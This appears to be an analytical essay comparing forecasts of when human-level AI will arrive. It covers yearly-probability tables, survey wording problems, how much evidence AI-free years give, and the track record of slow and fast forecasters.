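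- Metaculus, a website that pools its users' forecasts, showed a median of October 2032 for the "first general AI system" on its question list of 26 July 2026. The system must pass a long Turing test, answer exam questions, write code and assemble a model car.
- The blogger Scott Alexander, in *My AI Opinions* (2026), gave 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045 for AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs.

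| Forecast | Average yearly chance | Multiple of 1 in 200 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | 0.12% to 2030, 1.1% to 2050, 2.3% to 2100 | 0.25, 2.2, 4.5 | Rises |
| Tournament experts, 2022 | 0.37% to 2030, 2.8% to 2050, 2.5% to 2100 | 0.7, 5.7, 5.1 | Rises, then roughly flat |
| Samotsvety, 2023 | 4.5% to 2030, 3.1% to 2050, 1.3% to 2100 | 9, 6, 2.6 | Falls |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | 2.6% to 2027, 2.9% to 2047 | 5, 6 | Roughly flat |
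| Institute's expert panel, 2026 | 2.0% to 2050, 2.2% to 2100 | 4.0, 4.4 | Roughly flat |
| Metaculus, July 2026 | 11% to October 2032 | 21 | Unknown (one date) |
| Alexander, 2026 | 17% to 2027, 5.6% to 2034, 6.1% to 2045 | 35, 11, 12 | Falls, then roughly flat |

Only the tournament's figures up to 2030 are below 1 in 200. Davidson's forecast for 2036, about 1 in 190 a year, is therefore low by current standards, though many readers in 2021 may have found it high.

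Alexander's first figure is hard to reconcile with the rest of his essay. In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031, but his probabilities make any year before the end of 2027 several times as likely as 2031, so his numbers are best read as rough.

He mostly defers to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and prefers the later of its members' dates. The group's *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. AI could meet that definition long before it could do virtually any cognitive task, so a yearly chance of an Automated Coder would not be comparable with the other yearly chances. The group had moved its dates slightly earlier by August 2026.

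### How the question changes the answer

AI Impacts also asked some of its respondents when machines would be able to do every occupation, instead of every task. Their median was 2116, 69 years later than the median for tasks. That implies an average chance of 1 in 135 a year, instead of 1 in 35. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the two dates should be close.

The tournament produced a similar discrepancy. Hadshar reports that in a survey just after it ended, 78 superforecasters gave a median chance of 13% for AGI by 2070, or about 1 in 345 a year, whereas the tournament medians imply roughly 50% by then if the yearly chance was steady after 2050. The experts in the survey gave 25%, which averages 1 in 167 a year, close to 1 in 200. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully replace human labour cheaply or has an equally profound effect. It also reached more people than the tournament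 and offered no reward for accuracy, so we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the definition.

In November 2025 the forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s “Longitudinal Expert AI Panel” survey* criticised a question in the institute's current panel that offered three scenarios for 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. Even in the slow scenario, AI could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. The critic argued that these options would bias respondents towards expecting fast progress, because none of them described stagnation.

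One of the report's authors replied that the question asked which scenario would match best, so someone who expected even less progress could still choose the slow one. They added that more scenarios would have lengthened an already long survey, and that some respondents thought the slow scenario had already happened. This answers the complaint that sceptics had no option, but the scenarios may still have influenced people's answers. Testing that would require a second version of the question with different scenarios.

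The critic was clearly right about another fault. The institute had asked what share of panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, then reported the average answer for rapid progress, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. These are different quantities. Suppose a panellist gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose it if it happens and 20% if it doesn't. She should then expect a share of 36%. David Mathers, who had answered the survey, admitted that he had misread the question. The institute corrected its report, and Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the post that announced the panel, now has the new wording too.

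The 2026 question about AGI avoids this error because it asks for a probability. It still asks what the panel will agree on, so a panellist who expects colleagues to resist the label should give a later date than she expects for AGI itself. Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, made a separate complaint in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026). It objected that the institute's summary of another survey differed greatly from the full report, though that dispute was about whether AI will outdo human forecasters.

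The format of an answer can matter even more than the definition. In an earlier survey by the institute, the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents gave a percentage, but 1 in 15 million when they gave a "1 in X" figure and saw examples such as the chance of a lightning strike. The author who replied to the critic considered this a special problem of measuring tiny probabilities. But a yearly chance of human-level AI is also a small probability, so answers in the form "1 in X" are likely to be lower than answers given as percentages for a whole decade.

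### What years without human-level AI can show

Each year that passes without human-level AI is only weak evidence about which forecast is right. Ten such years in a row have a probability of 95% if the yearly chance is 1 in 200, and 60% if it is 1 in 20, so they favour the lower estimate by only 1.6 to 1. Someone who began with equal confidence in both would end the decade 61% sure of the lower one. It would take 50 years without human-level AI to favour it by 10 to 1.

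Evidence for a chance of 1 in 200 a year over the expert panel's 2% accumulates even more slowly. Ten years without human-level AI favour the lower estimate by less than 1.2 to 1, and reaching odds of 10 to 1 would take about 150 such years.

The arrival of human-level AI would be far more informative than another year without it. If it arrived next year, that would favour an annual chance of 1 in 20 over 1 in 200 by 10 to 1, but the evidence would come too late to help people prepare.

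Estimates based on measures of progress are easier to check before human-level AI arrives than a fixed yearly chance taken from a reference class. The fixed chance predicts hardly any earlier signs, so results on tests of AI can neither confirm nor refute it.

### The record of the slow forecasts

In Hanson's survey, Melanie Mitchell estimated in 2012 that analogical reasoning had come 5% of the way to human level in the previous twenty years. At that pace, it would have gained another 3.5 percentage points by 2026. Language processing, estimated at 20% in 2013, would have gained another 13 points and reached about a third of the way to human level.

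Progress in language seems to have gone much further than that, since GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing in the test by Hendrycks and colleagues. In 2014, Peter Norvig, a leading AI researcher, told Hanson he thought machines still had far to go in answering deeper questions.

Progress in analogical reasoning has also exceeded the estimate. One critic of Hanson gave a GPT-3-era OpenAI model ten letter puzzles from Mitchell's research, which involve tasks such as changing one string of letters by analogy with another. The model got nine right, and GPT-6 Astra has since done well on the unfamiliar puzzles of ARC-AGI-3. These results suggest that machines have come at least a tenth of the way to human-level analogical reasoning, though they don't prove that machines reason by analogy as well as people.

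Hanson was also impressed in 2012 by a program that described short videos in a sentence. Human judges rated 27% of its sentences as true and only 8% as describing something important in the video. Commercial models now routinely describe videos.

The slow estimates look better for robotics, which Jeff Legault put at 5%. In December 2025 the Metaculus forecast for a reliable general household robot was still mid-2032. Thore Husfeldt's field is explanations that people can understand. Language models now write fluent explanations, but these may not describe how the system reached its answer. Both cases are weak evidence for a forecast of centuries, because human-level AI doesn't need to handle objects, and fluent explanation is a large advance since 2012.

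In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, an undated answer from the period of GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E, Hanson gave a median of about 2150 for human-level AI and was "pretty sure" that it wouldn't arrive within thirty years. A constant hazard with that median would be about 1 in 185 a year, which would give it a 15% chance of arriving within those thirty years. Hanson therefore agrees with the 1-in-200 forecaster about the typical wait but considers an early arrival less likely.

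Hanson gave two reasons. First, impressive demonstrations have appeared in every decade since 1950, and in 1983 he left graduate school for AI research because of them, far too early. Second, the world spends a tiny fraction as much on AI as it pays human workers, and this fraction had risen very slowly. Growth is no longer slow. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) reports that the revenue of Anthropic, a leading AI company, was growing at an annualised 8,400%. AI revenue is still very small compared with human pay, but Hanson's indicator is now moving in the direction he said would be a reason to worry.

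### Forecasters who underestimated benchmarks

Experts who expect human-level AI much sooner than Hanson does have also underestimated recent progress. In late 2025 the institute's panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert expected.

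The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concluded that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. It also mentioned that experts and superforecasters had earlier made inaccurate forecasts on three other tests, two of knowledge and reading and one of mathematics. The 33% figure calls for some caution because it represents five problems out of 15. Earlier models had together solved three of the 15, so GPT-5.2 added only two.

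In spring 2026 the panel forecast the length of software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year. Experts expected 3.4 hours and superforecasters 3.5. METR measured 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview before the survey closed. The median expert gave even odds of reaching eight hours by 2030. Eight hours is 1.4 doublings above METR's measurement, which would take under six months if horizons doubled every four months. The experts must therefore have expected a sharp slowdown or given the trend little weight.

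Some forecasters with short timelines also underestimated progress. A METR researcher wrote in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026) that software forecasts from 14 January already felt much too conservative a month or so later. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scored forecasts against 18 months of events. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most and AI experts less, while company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Developments the leaders expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

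Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a few exceptions, in which forecasters overestimated progress. On one test the models fell short of the forecasts, although 87% of the problems had been solved at some point by at least one model. Epoch AI thought the miss was too small to justify changing one's views much.

These errors count against a late date for human-level AI only if the forecaster chose that date because she expected slow progress on tests. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores, so the two beliefs are connected for many forecasters.

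### The record of the fast forecasts

Progress has also been slower than some fast forecasts predicted. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. When the group later graded its predictions, it found that progress was behind the scenario's schedule. This error is much smaller than Hanson's for language. If progress ran at two thirds of the expected speed, something due in two years would take three, though that delay would still matter a great deal to anyone who had planned for 2027.

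The Metaculus forecast for "weakly general AI" moved later between 2025 and 2026, despite rapid progress. By July 2026 its median was August 2028, the same year as in October 2022. The date for the more demanding "first general AI system" moved from 2040 to 2032 over the same period. Part of the explanation may be that the weaker milestone requires one system to pass several tests, including learning the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. AI companies have little reason to prove that their latest system can do this.

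Opinion among people who follow AI closely has also swung back and forth. Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* that short forecasts spread after OpenAI released its first reasoning models, but by the end of 2025 people expected human-level AI later than they had before those models. Forecasts then shortened again. The programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. The actual arrival date of human-level AI can't have moved back and forth like this within a year, so much of the change was overreaction to the latest news. A fixed yearly chance avoids such swings, but it also wouldn't change in response to news that mattered.

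Over a longer period, forecasts of human-level AI have mostly moved earlier. In *Shrinking AGI timelines*, 80,000 Hours found that all five groups it reviewed had brought their dates forward in recent years, though it considered none of the groups especially reliable.

Some forecasters who expect fast progress have made predictions that could soon prove wrong. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raised its author's estimate of the chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. It also predicts that, by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of certain easy-to-check software tasks that would take people years or even decades. A clear failure of that prediction would be better evidence against the forecast than several more years without human-level AI.

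### Whether the milestone has already been reached

All these comparisons assume that human-level AI doesn't exist yet, which some people now dispute. In September 2026, the Spanish newspaper *Expansión* reported that OpenAI's president had linked GPT-6 Astra to AGI. It also reported that ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, had not made that claim, and that Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of claims about AI, had denied it.

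In the same month, the economist Alex Tabarrok (2026), in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's view that the Singularity, the point at which AI begins to transform the world beyond recognition, "has already started". Aaronson said he would have agreed in 2006 if someone had shown him the news of the past few weeks. Although he still unloads his own dishwasher, he expects that no one will ever again need him to prove a theorem.

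His test has the advantage of holding people to a standard set before the results were known. But the start of a transformation is a looser milestone than human-level AI. Human-level AI has not yet been reached, since OpenAI's agents still fail at most of the company's longer research tasks.

Economic changes may not show when AGI arrived, either. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026) that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Alexander expects much faster change, but even he gives only a 50% chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. Two observers who agree on all the facts could therefore date AGI a decade apart if one goes by what AI can do and the other by the work it is actually doing.

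Even a small doubt about whether human-level AI has arrived can outweigh the evidence from a year in which it probably didn't. Suppose someone thinks yearly chances of 1 in 20 and 1 in 200 are equally likely. If a year clearly passes without human-level AI, her confidence in 1 in 20 falls from 50% to 49%. If she instead ends the year thinking there is a 10% chance that it has arrived, her confidence rises to 53%.
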